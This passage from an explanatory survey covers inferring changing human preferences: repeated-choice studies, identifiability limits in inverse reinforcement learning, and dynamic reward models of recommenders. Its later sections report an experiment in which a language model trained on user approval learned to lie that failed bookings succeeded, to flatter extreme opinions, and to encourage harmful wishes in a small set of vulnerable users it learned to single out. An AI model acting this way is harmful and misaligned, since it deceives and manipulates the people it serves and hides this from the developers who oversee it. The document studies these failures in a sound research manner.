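Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts and the side on which each patient appeared, so that people would not recognise the repeats. In the easiest two of the six, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and in the hardest two the facts split four against four. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions. The results cover only these 404, who may well be more careful than the others.

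One of the study's two measures is response stability, the share of times that a person gives her more common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who sees a pair six times and picks patient A five times scores 5/6, or 0.83. On average, people departed from their more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, with higher rates for harder comparisons. Even 20% indicates less steady answers than it seems to, because random answers usually produce a majority too. Someone who tossed a coin for all six answers would depart from her more common answer only about 34% of the time on average.

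Model stability measures whether a person weighs the facts in the same way from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers and had each person's models judge 10,000 new pairs of patients. They then corrected the rate of agreement for luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

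If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.35/0.5, or 0.70. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, as they would if preferences changed gradually, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

Neither measure separates noise from a change in preference. A person who slips often will produce a somewhat different model each time, even if her views never change. The two scores had a correlation of 0.65. Keswani and colleagues argue that the unsteady answers were more than random noise, because they were more common on comparisons that a person found difficult, among people who weighed more facts, and among people who took longer. But the noisy-choice rule also predicts the link with difficulty, since people slip most when two options are close.

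Better evidence comes from splitting people at the midpoint of each measure and following the four groups over time.

| Repeated answers | Model | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied on few facts, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | Began with more facts, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Weighed many facts throughout, with little change |
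| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Weighed many facts, and kept changing their importance |

The narrowing in the first two rows has a direction, so it is unlikely to be only noise. People may have discovered which facts they thought mattered, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues accept that their data fit both explanations. The people in the third row could have had a fixed but complicated way of deciding that often left them near a tie. Those in the last row answered faster than those in the third, which suggests they thought less. They may also have had no settled view about kidneys.

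The instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained models on some of the answers and tested them on the rest. When they fitted a separate model to each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but that model did worse for all four groups.

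Errors in the least steady group also tended to grow with time since training, for models trained on three of the first four sessions. This is the study's best evidence of real change, because noise alone would not make a model's errors grow over time. But the study covers only a week or two, and its participants knew their answers would not affect whether any patient got a kidney.

### Asking again

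Keswani and colleagues repeated comparisons both within and between sessions, but their stability score pools the two. Separating them gives a simple test. We ask some questions twice in one session, far enough apart that people won't remember their first answer, and again weeks later. We then compare how often answers reverse within a session and between sessions, and check whether the reversals mostly go one way.

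In an invented case, fifty customers of a café each make four comparisons between a sweetened drink and the same drink without sugar. The café's app asks each question twice on a Monday and once more a month later. The answers reverse in 20 of the 200 same-day pairs (10%) and in 50 of the 200 pairs a month apart (25%).

If momentary slips were the only cause, the two rates would be about the same, because people would slip as often in one month as in the next. A slip rate of about 5% per answer is enough to explain the 10%, since either answer in a pair may be the wrong one. It can't explain the 25%. Suppose that a share c of the rankings really turned over during the month. Those pairs would reverse 90% of the time, with slips hiding the rest, and the others would still reverse 10% of the time:

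0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.25

If slips are equally likely on every question, this gives c = 0.19, so about one ranking in five changed. With only 20 pairs of each kind, the same rates would mean two reversals in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The direction of the reversals provides a separate check. If people's preferences are fixed and only their answers vary, reversals should be equally common in both directions, even if most people like sugar. Someone who picks sweet 80% of the time has a 16% chance of answering sweet and then plain (0.8 × 0.2), and the same chance of answering plain and then sweet. If 40 of the café's 50 reversals went from sweet to plain, its customers' preferences probably shifted towards plain drinks. An even split would not rule out change, because some people may have given up sugar while others took it up.

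The 25% disagreement could also come from moods that last a day. If Monday was cold and the later day hot, people might have wanted different drinks without any lasting change of taste. A third sitting helps distinguish a lasting change from daily swings. If tastes changed once, between the first two sittings, answers from the second and third should disagree only about 10% of the time. If tastes swing from day to day, answers from any two days should disagree about 25% of the time.

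Older answers can also help distinguish the two. If each answer perfectly measured a changing preference, earlier answers would not improve a prediction of the next choice once we had the latest answer. If answers are noisy measures of a fixed preference, earlier ones should still help. Chen and Risen applied this test to the 40 students who chose last and concluded that noise must account for some of the movement in their rankings, but their counts offer little support for this. Of the 31 students who ranked the same print higher both times, 28 chose it. The other nine reversed their ranking, and eight of them chose the print they ranked higher the second time. The older ranking made almost no difference, though nine people are too few to settle the question.

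Repeating a question can't show whether asking it the first time created the preference. If the app's first screen shows the sweet drink with a picture of cream on top, customers may pick it and then stick to it, and the low reversal rate will look like evidence of a settled taste. The café would have to vary the picture and the order of the drinks at random and see whether customers' first answers changed with them. It could also ask some customers the questions for the first time in the second month, to check whether having answered before affects what people say.

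Customers who remember a question may repeat their earlier answer to be consistent. This would lower the reversal rate within a sitting, so too many of the later reversals would be taken for changed preferences. Repeating a question also doesn't reveal mistakes that a person makes every time, such as always misreading the label on a drink.

Even a clear and lasting shift doesn't show what caused it. The café's customers may have thought about their health, got used to a new recipe or responded to the app's own advertising. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices, but those reasons need checking. The jam tasters gave reasons for choices they had never made, and the people with the steadiest answers about kidneys tended to say they relied on more facts than their choices showed. We can check whether a stated reason predicts other choices, as with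 Anna's reason for giving up meat. A customer who has gone off sweet coffee because of the calories, for example, should also hesitate over full-fat milk.

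## Inferring preferences that change over time

Asking the café's customers the same questions again can show that their preferences have shifted. A shift is harder to detect for a system that mostly observes behaviour, because it must also assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want. That assumption causes problems even when preferences stay the same.

### Three readings of one behaviour

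Suppose the coffee drinker always adds sugar at home and always drinks it plain at work. A system that has observed her long enough to predict every cup still has to infer what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function together with a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all her skill, biases and mistakes. The system sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, and at least three pairs would produce hers:

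- **She is rational.** Her reward function gives 1 to sugar at home and to plain coffee at work, and 0 to anything else. Her planner picks the option with the highest reward.
- **She always gets it wrong.** Her reward function gives −1 to sugar at home and to plain coffee at work, and 0 to anything else. Her planner picks the option with the lowest reward.
- **She wants nothing.** Her reward function gives 0 to everything. Her planner is the rule "sugar at home, plain at work", which it follows whatever the rewards are.

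All three pairs predict every cup correctly, but a system that wanted to help her would act differently on each. It would leave a rational drinker alone, swap the drinks of one who always chooses wrongly, and have no reason to do anything for one who wants nothing. Any other reward function fits her behaviour too, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it. Watching a person in other kitchens helps if they never err, but it doesn't help here, since some planner fits whatever she does there too. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

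When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. This measure cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both parts of any pair that fits gives another pair that fits equally well, and its program is only slightly longer.

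Simplicity also favours the wrong kind of explanation. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour, so the pair must contain roughly as much information as the behaviour does. The three readings above contain the behaviour and almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A believable account of the drinker is probably longer. Perhaps she prefers plain coffee everywhere, but at home she reaches for the sugar out of habit, especially when she is tired. A program for this would have to specify how strong the habit is and how much tiredness adds to it.

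Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but label it a conjecture. The rest depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true account of the drinker is only one character long. They argue that no reasonable language would be like that, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

They conclude that the system needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It cannot learn these from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. If someone puts salt in her coffee, sips it and swears, everyone at the table concludes that she made a mistake. The noisy-choice rule also contains a normative assumption, that people lean towards what they prefer, and this is enough to exclude the drinker who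 always gets it wrong.

The result matters more for ordinary cases, where the system has to decide how much of the sugar the drinker takes at home is due to taste and how much to habit, because nobody is likely to build a system that assumes people want the opposite of whatever they choose. People disagree about such judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a well-known betting puzzle, in which people gave different answers about what was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the drinker takes sugar while trying to give it up, whether the sugar is her preference or her mistake depends on an assumption that her behaviour cannot confirm.

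### When a reversal is not a change

People can also reverse their choices while their reward function stays the same, because of how they discount future rewards. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k is a positive constant, so each further step of delay shrinks the reward by a smaller proportion.

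Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a woman who is thinking of joining a gym. Buying a membership costs her 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. Going home is worth 0, and k is 1. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so she buys. Once she has the membership, exercise is the next step, and it is worth

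−16 + 30/2 = −1

so she goes home. An observer could easily conclude that she had lost interest in exercise, although her reward function never changed. Only exponential discounting rules out reversals of this kind.

Her behaviour also depends on how well she knows herself. Skalse and Abate call her naïve if she doesn't foresee the reversal, buys the membership and wastes it. A sophisticated woman with the same reward function foresees the reversal and doesn't buy the membership, while a resolute one sticks to her original plan and exercises. A system that assumes the wrong type will misinterpret her behaviour.

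Even if the system knows that she is naïve and discounts hyperbolically, other reward functions fit her behaviour. Suppose that buying the membership gives her a pleasure worth 1, while exercising has a reward of −1 and brings no benefit. Before she buys, the membership is worth 1 to her, and afterwards exercise is worth −1. These values are the same as under the earlier reward function, so the noisy-choice rule predicts the same behaviour. With β = 1, she buys 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time.

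A system might help her plan without her bias towards the present by adding up the rewards without discounting. With the original numbers, it should encourage her to exercise, since the plan is worth 30 − 16 − 1 = 13. With the alternative numbers, her best plan is to buy the membership and go home. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment, and that it remains however many of her choices the system observes. Other kinds of evidence could resolve it, such as how she feels a month after she starts to exercise. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) addresses the reverse problem of inferring how people discount when their reward function is already known.

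### Small errors in the model of choice

A system's model of how people choose will never be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. They prove that any error, however small, in the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of a person's actions can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one.

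Any error in the discount rate, however small, makes an enormous difference for some reward functions. Suppose a person discounts each week's delay by a factor of 0.90, so 100 next week is worth 90 now. If her reward function gives her 90 in some situation and takes away 100 a week later, the two amounts cancel, and we can't tell from her choices whether her reward function includes the pair. With a factor of 0.91, the pair is worth −1, and a pair a thousand times as large is worth −1,000.

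An error about β doesn't cause this harm, because it rescales the whole reward function without changing the ranking. This holds if the system knows the person's behaviour exactly, but not if it has seen only a few of their choices.

These results describe the worst case, and few people's reward functions are likely to contain huge amounts that happen to cancel. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that ruling out such reward functions in advance might avoid some of the problem, though this would require being sure that the true one had not been ruled out. They also cite somewhat encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of choice led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

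### If the reward may change at every step

So far the reward function has stayed the same. If it can change without limit, the system can explain any behaviour. For example, the drinker's reward function could give 1 each morning to whatever she chose that day and 0 to the alternative, so that she made the best choice every time. A hundred mornings of sugar or no sugar allow 2¹⁰⁰ different records, and this explanation makes every one of them perfectly rational without predicting what she will choose tomorrow.

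The noisy-choice rule has the same weakness. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) starts from an earlier proof that for any pattern of choice probabilities over time, some changing reward function fits it. For a single choice with β = 1, the reward of each option can be the logarithm of its probability at that moment. If the drinker takes sugar 80% of the time, sugar gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 and plain coffee gets ln 0.2 = −1.61, which gives the same gap of 1.39 as before. If she takes it 30% of the time next month, the gap becomes −0.85. When choices have later consequences, even more reward functions fit.

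A system that drops the static-preference assumption therefore needs another assumption to replace it. Shehab and colleagues offer two. The first is that the reward function rarely changes, so the best explanation is the one with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each stretch for as long as one constant reward function can explain it, and they prove that this finds the minimum number of switches. The second is that the reward function combines a few features, such as sweetness and cost, whose weights change over time.

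Economists have a similar approach. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2013), in *Prices versus Preferences*, find the smallest change in tastes that would make people's purchases consistent, given the prices they faced. They use this method to ask how much of the fall in tobacco consumption came from prices and how much from changing tastes. Because the method estimates the minimum change in tastes, it finds none if rising prices can explain the whole fall, even if many smokers have come to dislike cigarettes.

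### Ten weeks of coffee

Suppose the drinker has one coffee a day, and her chance of adding sugar falls evenly from 90% in the first week to 30% in the tenth. If her choices over the 70 days match these chances exactly, a static model fitted to the whole record gives a 60% chance of sugar, or log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Her current chance is 30%, or log-odds of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The static model therefore gets the direction of her preference wrong as well as its strength, and a system that relied on it would keep adding sugar even though she now usually goes without.

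The rule of fewest switches doesn't suit this drinker either, because her chance of adding sugar is different every week and the rule needs nine switches to describe her. It works well for someone who gives up sugar overnight, since that change takes only one switch to describe.

Growing carelessness can explain only part of the fall. If her preference for sugar stayed the same while β dropped towards 0, her choices would approach a coin toss. That could take her from 90% to 50%, which she reaches in week 7, but no lower. Something else must have changed by then, and at least five explanations fit.

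| Explanation | What changed | Observation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Sweet coffee gives her less pleasure | She rates cups of different sweetness without knowing which is which, at the start and again later |
| Belief | She has read that sugar harms her teeth | Offer a sweetener that she trusts not to harm them |
| Price | Her café has begun to charge for sugar | Make sugar free again for a week |
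| Habit | She now makes coffee in a kitchen where the sugar is out of reach | See what she does in a kitchen where it is to hand |
| Attempt to quit | She still wants sugar but is resisting it | Ask whether she would like someone to remove the sugar bowl |

The system hardly needs to know which explanation is right to predict tomorrow's cup, as long as her circumstances stay the same. But if the café drops the charge, the system does need to know. A drinker who was avoiding the cost may go back to 90%, while one who has lost her liking for sugar will stay near 30%.

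None of these tests is conclusive. A woman who is trying to quit sugar might take it when it is free because it tempts her, and the system would then wrongly infer that the price had made her cut down. Her reason can also change over time. She might cut down because of her teeth and then lose her liking for sweet coffee, much as people on low-salt diets came to prefer less salt. By week 10, offering her a harmless sweetener would not bring her back to sweet coffee, even though worry about her teeth started the change. The system may also have caused the fall in her sugar use, for instance by buying less sugar.

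### Giving recent choices more weight

The simplest remedy is to give older choices less weight. The system multiplies the weight of each choice by the same number between 0 and 1, once for every week since it was made. The results for the coffee drinker are as follows.

| Weight kept each week | Estimated chance of sugar | Log-odds | Precision equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (static fit) | 60% | 0.41 | 70 mornings |
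| 80% | 49% | −0.05 | 51 mornings |
| 50% | 37% | −0.55 | 21 mornings |
| None (last week only) | 30% | −0.85 | 7 mornings |

The less weight the system gives to her older choices, the closer its estimate gets to her current preference, but the more that estimate depends on chance. With real data, a single week could easily contain four sugared coffees, or none. The right weighting depends on how quickly her preference is changing, which is usually unknown in advance.

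*Right Now, Wrong Then* applies this idea to language models. It gives more weight to recent comparisons in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The adapted method requires a date for every comparison. It allows preferences to change in any pattern, including sudden jumps, but assumes a limit on the total amount of change. For a simplified class of models, it guarantees a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one for current preferences. The bound gets looser as the limit rises.

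The researchers tested the method on simulated changes. In some tests, they labelled the older comparisons with one reward model and the newer ones with another, switching either suddenly or gradually. The method clearly outperformed training that ignored dates, and did about as well when nothing had changed. Real people may change less neatly than one reward model replacing another. Since training happens once, on a fixed set of comparisons, the model will also slowly go out of date after release.

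### Modelling the change itself

Recency weighting always lags behind a steady trend, but a system can avoid this lag by including the trend in its model. In the coffee example, a straight line from the first week's log-odds to the last week's falls by about 0.34 a week. The line gives a probability of 30% for week 10 and a forecast of 23% for week 11.

The forecast depends heavily on what the system assumes. Shehab and colleagues mention earlier work that used a random walk, in which each step adds a random amount to the previous value. A random walk has no direction, so its best forecast is that the drinker will stay near 30%. The straight line predicts that she will take sugar only 7% of the time by week 15. Ten weeks of data may not be enough to tell which model is better, but another five weeks probably would be. Shehab and colleagues also mention methods that assume a known number of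 distinct periods, each with its own reward function, but a system would rarely know that number beforehand.

Some methods track changing preferences without a detailed model of how they change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that corrects its estimate by a step of constant size whenever new evidence arrives. Many algorithms shrink their steps over time so that the estimate settles down, but this would make the system respond more and more slowly to changes in the drinker's preferences. The paper analyses how well the algorithm tracks a reward function that jumps at random between values. The algorithm can run without being given the rule behind the jumps, but the analysis assumes that one exists.

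Researchers can test any of these models on the next few weeks of choices. An accurate forecast would support the assumed pattern of change, but it wouldn't show whether the drinker had stopped liking sugar or was avoiding the charge.

### Modelling a person who is still learning

The drinker may have changed because she discovered that she liked plain coffee better. Perhaps she had hardly ever tried it, because her parents put sugar in every cup. Her reward function would then be the same in both weeks, and only her estimate of it would have changed. A record of her ratings could help show whether this is what happened. If she enjoyed her first plain cup as much as her fortieth, she was discovering a preference she already had, but if the fortieth tasted much better, her liking changed.

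*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that people who are still learning can reveal more about their preferences than people whose choices have settled. Someone who tries honey in her coffee for two weeks and syrup for one morning before settling on plain coffee has given some evidence that she prefers honey to syrup. A system that started watching after she settled would learn only that she likes plain coffee best. Treating the person as a learner improved the inference in most of the cases studied, even when the system was wrong about the details of how the person learned.

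*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also infers a reward function from behaviour that is still improving, but its tests use simple motion-planning tasks, which are very different from a person's taste in coffee.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what a system can and cannot infer from two kinds of learner. In both cases the system sees what the learner chooses but not how much she enjoys it, and her true reward function stays fixed.

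The first kind is a no-regret learner. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not always choosing the best option, and her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Predicting that her favourite is whatever she chose last time is a very crude strategy, but it works for her. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions is at most her regret plus 1. So if she has lost 10 units of reward over 100 mornings, the system loses at most 11.

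But no strategy can reliably learn how strongly such a person prefers one option to another. Suppose she drinks plain coffee every morning from the start. She might love it and hate sugar, or she might like coffee equally with or without sugar and have no reason to switch. Both reward functions fit a learner with no regret, so whichever one the system guesses, it may be wrong forever.

The second kind of learner follows the noisy-choice rule using her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse a strategy for this case in which the system treats the share of past occasions on which she chose each option as her probability of choosing it. It then infers the rewards from these probabilities, which requires knowing β. They prove that the strategy's average error shrinks towards zero, including its error about how strongly she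 prefers one option to another, though their bound on the error is weak when she very rarely chooses some option. They also conjecture that some method could closely match her choice probabilities, but have not proved it.

This guarantee is of limited use for the coffee drinker in week 10, because her overall share is still 60%. If she stays at 30% from then on, the share will be 45% in week 20 and still 36% in week 50. The strategy eventually reaches the right answer because it assumes that her reward function is fixed and that her early choices were exploration. If her liking keeps changing, it may never do so.

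The no-regret model doesn't fit her well either. If she has learned that plain coffee is better for her and still takes sugar on three mornings in ten, she keeps losing a little every week, so her average regret never reaches zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the noisy-choice learner is not a realistic model of people with limited reasoning ability, and leave more realistic models to later work.

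### Asking

Asking the drinker what has changed could improve all these methods, but she may not know the answer or be willing to give it. She could be as wrong about her reasons as the jam tasters were, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's views of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Still, a short conversation can help a system distinguish between explanations that it couldn't tell apart by observing 70 mornings of coffee. It can also supply some of the normative assumptions that her behaviour doesn't provide. Suppose she tells the system that she wants sugar most mornings and is glad whenever she goes without. Then the 30% of mornings when she takes sugar are lapses, and a system that added sugar on three mornings in ten to match her habit would be reproducing her mistakes.

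## When the system changes the preferences it is learning

A system that buys the coffee drinker's sugar and makes her coffee helps to shape the tastes it is learning. Developers usually train such a system to score well on some measure of how satisfied she is. It can raise that score by giving her more of what she wants, or by changing her so that she wants what it already gives her.

### How a system can gain by changing people

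Carroll and colleagues show how this could happen to Alice, the user who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Suppose its developers train the assistant to maximise her long-term satisfaction. Constantly encouraging her to eat well is difficult for both of them. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more, because she then enjoys her fast food without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

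The same paper describes a case where the system gains by changing someone, even though she doesn't want what it does either before or after the change. In a coffee version of this case, a machine can serve either good coffee or coffee with an additive that makes the drinker easier to please at the next cup. In her ordinary state, she rates good coffee 5 and the additive coffee 0. When she is easily pleased, she rates them 25 and 20. She returns to her ordinary state as soon as she has a good coffee.

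Three good coffees get a total rating of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Two coffees with the additive followed by a good one get 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The drinker prefers good coffee by 5 points in both states, but a machine that maximises her total rating gives her the additive in every cup except the last.

This result depends on treating her ratings in the two states as being on one scale, and we can't confirm from her choices that they are. If we subtract 20 from both ratings in the easily pleased state, she still prefers good coffee by 5 points, but the machine no longer gains anything from the additive. A system trained on raw ratings or clicks adds them up without any such adjustment, so it can score higher by moving people into a state in which they give higher ratings or click more.

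### The dynamic reward model

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five elements:

- **S**, the possible states of the outside world, such as whether the sugar bowl is full.
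- **Θ**, the person's possible cognitive states. A single one is written θ.
- **A**, the actions open to the system, such as adding sugar or doing nothing.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, if they are now in s and θ and the system takes action a.
- **Rθ(s, a, s′)**, a separate reward function for each cognitive state, which scores the step from s to s′ under action a.

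T represents the system's influence, because the system's action can affect the person's next cognitive state as well as the world. The family of reward functions allows people in different cognitive states to judge the same event differently. For example, a woman who is trying to give up sugar may judge the same sweet coffee differently a month later, when she has stopped trying.

The model doesn't determine whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. A simple one, which they call real-time reward, scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that moment and adds up the scores. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do roughly this, because each click depends on the user's cognitive state when she clicks.

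A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how someone rates an outcome, because current methods of learning rewards cannot separate these. A woman who has just had breakfast rates a second breakfast low, and a learned reward function may record this as a change in what she values. Carroll and colleagues doubt that it should count as such a change, but they do not settle the question in their model. A change of reward in the model is therefore not always a change of preference in the ordinary sense.

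To define influence, they imagine a policy that always does nothing. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) Under this inactive policy, the person passes through some sequence of cognitive states θ0, θ1, θ2 and so on, with certain probabilities. This is her natural reward evolution. A policy π influences her reward if it gives a different distribution over these sequences:

P(θ0, θ1, … | π) ≠ P(θ0, θ1, … | inactive policy)

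An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person in this sense.

By this definition, a system can influence someone whose preferences stay the same. If the coffee drinker would have given up sugar by June without the machine, but with it she still takes sugar in June, the machine has influenced her. Side effects count too, even if they don't help the system score well. The definition applies whether or not the influence is good, so a tutor who teaches someone to enjoy algebra also influences that person.

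### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob gives each action an illustrative score, which depends on the state he is in when the system takes it.

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
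|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob hates the conspiracy theories, while influenced Bob wants more of them. The plan that maximises real-time reward depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up the scores.

| Horizon | Do nothing throughout | Show them throughout | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
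| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 | Do nothing |
| 3 steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |

Plans that mix the two actions do worse than the better plan in each row. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one, so by the third step it has made up for the loss. After that, the gap between the two unmixed plans grows by 90 points with every step.

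A stronger objection from natural Bob would only delay the outcome. If he scored the first step at −1,000, influence would still be the higher-scoring choice from the thirteenth step on. His objection could rule out influence at every horizon only if it grew with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues point out that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two would keep responding to each other in this way without end.

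They also prove a more general result for settings with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average score per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough, because the accumulated gain eventually outweighs any one-off loss from changing her.

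### Why changing the horizon isn't enough

Stopping the system from looking more than two steps ahead would protect Bob, but a short horizon can cause other problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now, but the reader then trusts the site less and enjoys its later recommendations less.

Suppose a trusting reader gives an honest article a score of 5 and clickbait 8, but gives everything 1 after she has seen any clickbait. These scores are invented. A system with a one-step horizon shows her clickbait because it scores higher. A system with a two-step horizon shows the honest article first, because an honest article followed by clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait earns 8 + 1 = 9.

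It still ends with clickbait, because the loss of trust falls outside its two steps. A system that makes a fresh two-step plan after every article avoids clickbait, because each plan starts with an honest article and the system never reaches the second step. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Lengthening the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. A recommender that plans over months may drop clickbait, which drives readers away, and instead keep them by making its use a habit. A system that plans only ten steps ahead cannot plan influence that takes twenty. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is the better plan only at intermediate horizons. The system loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing would gain 1 point a step.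 Influence yields a higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested the system at 5 and 20 would miss the problem.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. The system picked one video at a time, but the watch time it predicted included the later effects of each choice. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will behave more and more like one that plans ahead.

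### Training on users' approval

These results concern systems that find the best possible strategy. Real training might never find strategies that change or deceive people, even when they would increase reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose makers had already trained it to behave safely.

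The researchers had the model talk with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs up, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings. In the first tests, the model could win every user's approval by harmful means.

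| Conversation | What the model learned to do | What this would change in a real user |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by drugs, theft or violence talks to a chatbot therapist | Encourage the temptation | Possibly nothing new, since the user already has the desire |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip | A belief about the booking, or the plan to travel |
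| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | The user's choice, and perhaps later preferences |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Possibly nothing new, since the user already holds the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A short horizon did not prevent it, since the conversations were only one or two exchanges long. In the booking conversations, for example, users tended to give an honest report of the error a thumbs down. They couldn't see that the tool had failed, so a lie earned approval at once, and the conversation ended before they could find out.

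Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by assuming that most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. They gave some users a background suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest a background suggesting independence. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from these cues and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of 50 conversations would expect to see one with a vulnerable user, and would have a 36% chance of seeing none.

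To prevent this, the researchers added standard safety examples throughout training, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

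The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but much weaker evidence about changes in people, because its users were simulated and could not acquire lasting tastes. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the conversations about harmful choices are unrealistic, because the simulated user who makes the harmful choice then has a good experience and rates the chatbot more highly. Real people who start smoking may regret it, though perhaps only long after they have rated the conversation.

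In two of the four settings, the model mainly exploited wishes or opinions that users already had. A rise in satisfaction therefore doesn't show that a system has changed anyone's preferences. The system may have found people who reward flattery and flattered them. To tell whether it changed preferences or exploited existing ones, researchers would have to measure users' preferences before and after they talked to the chatbot, and compare them with those of similar users who had talked to a different one.

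Earlier work on language models gives similar evidence and has the same limit. Williams and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 which found that models tend to confirm users' beliefs and gave some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to this. They also cite a 2024 study in which such training led models to mislead their raters into giving wrong feedback on factual and coding questions. This affected the raters' beliefs about whether an answer was correct, but it isn't evidence that they came to want different things or kept believing the wrong answers.

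### Evidence from platforms and recommenders

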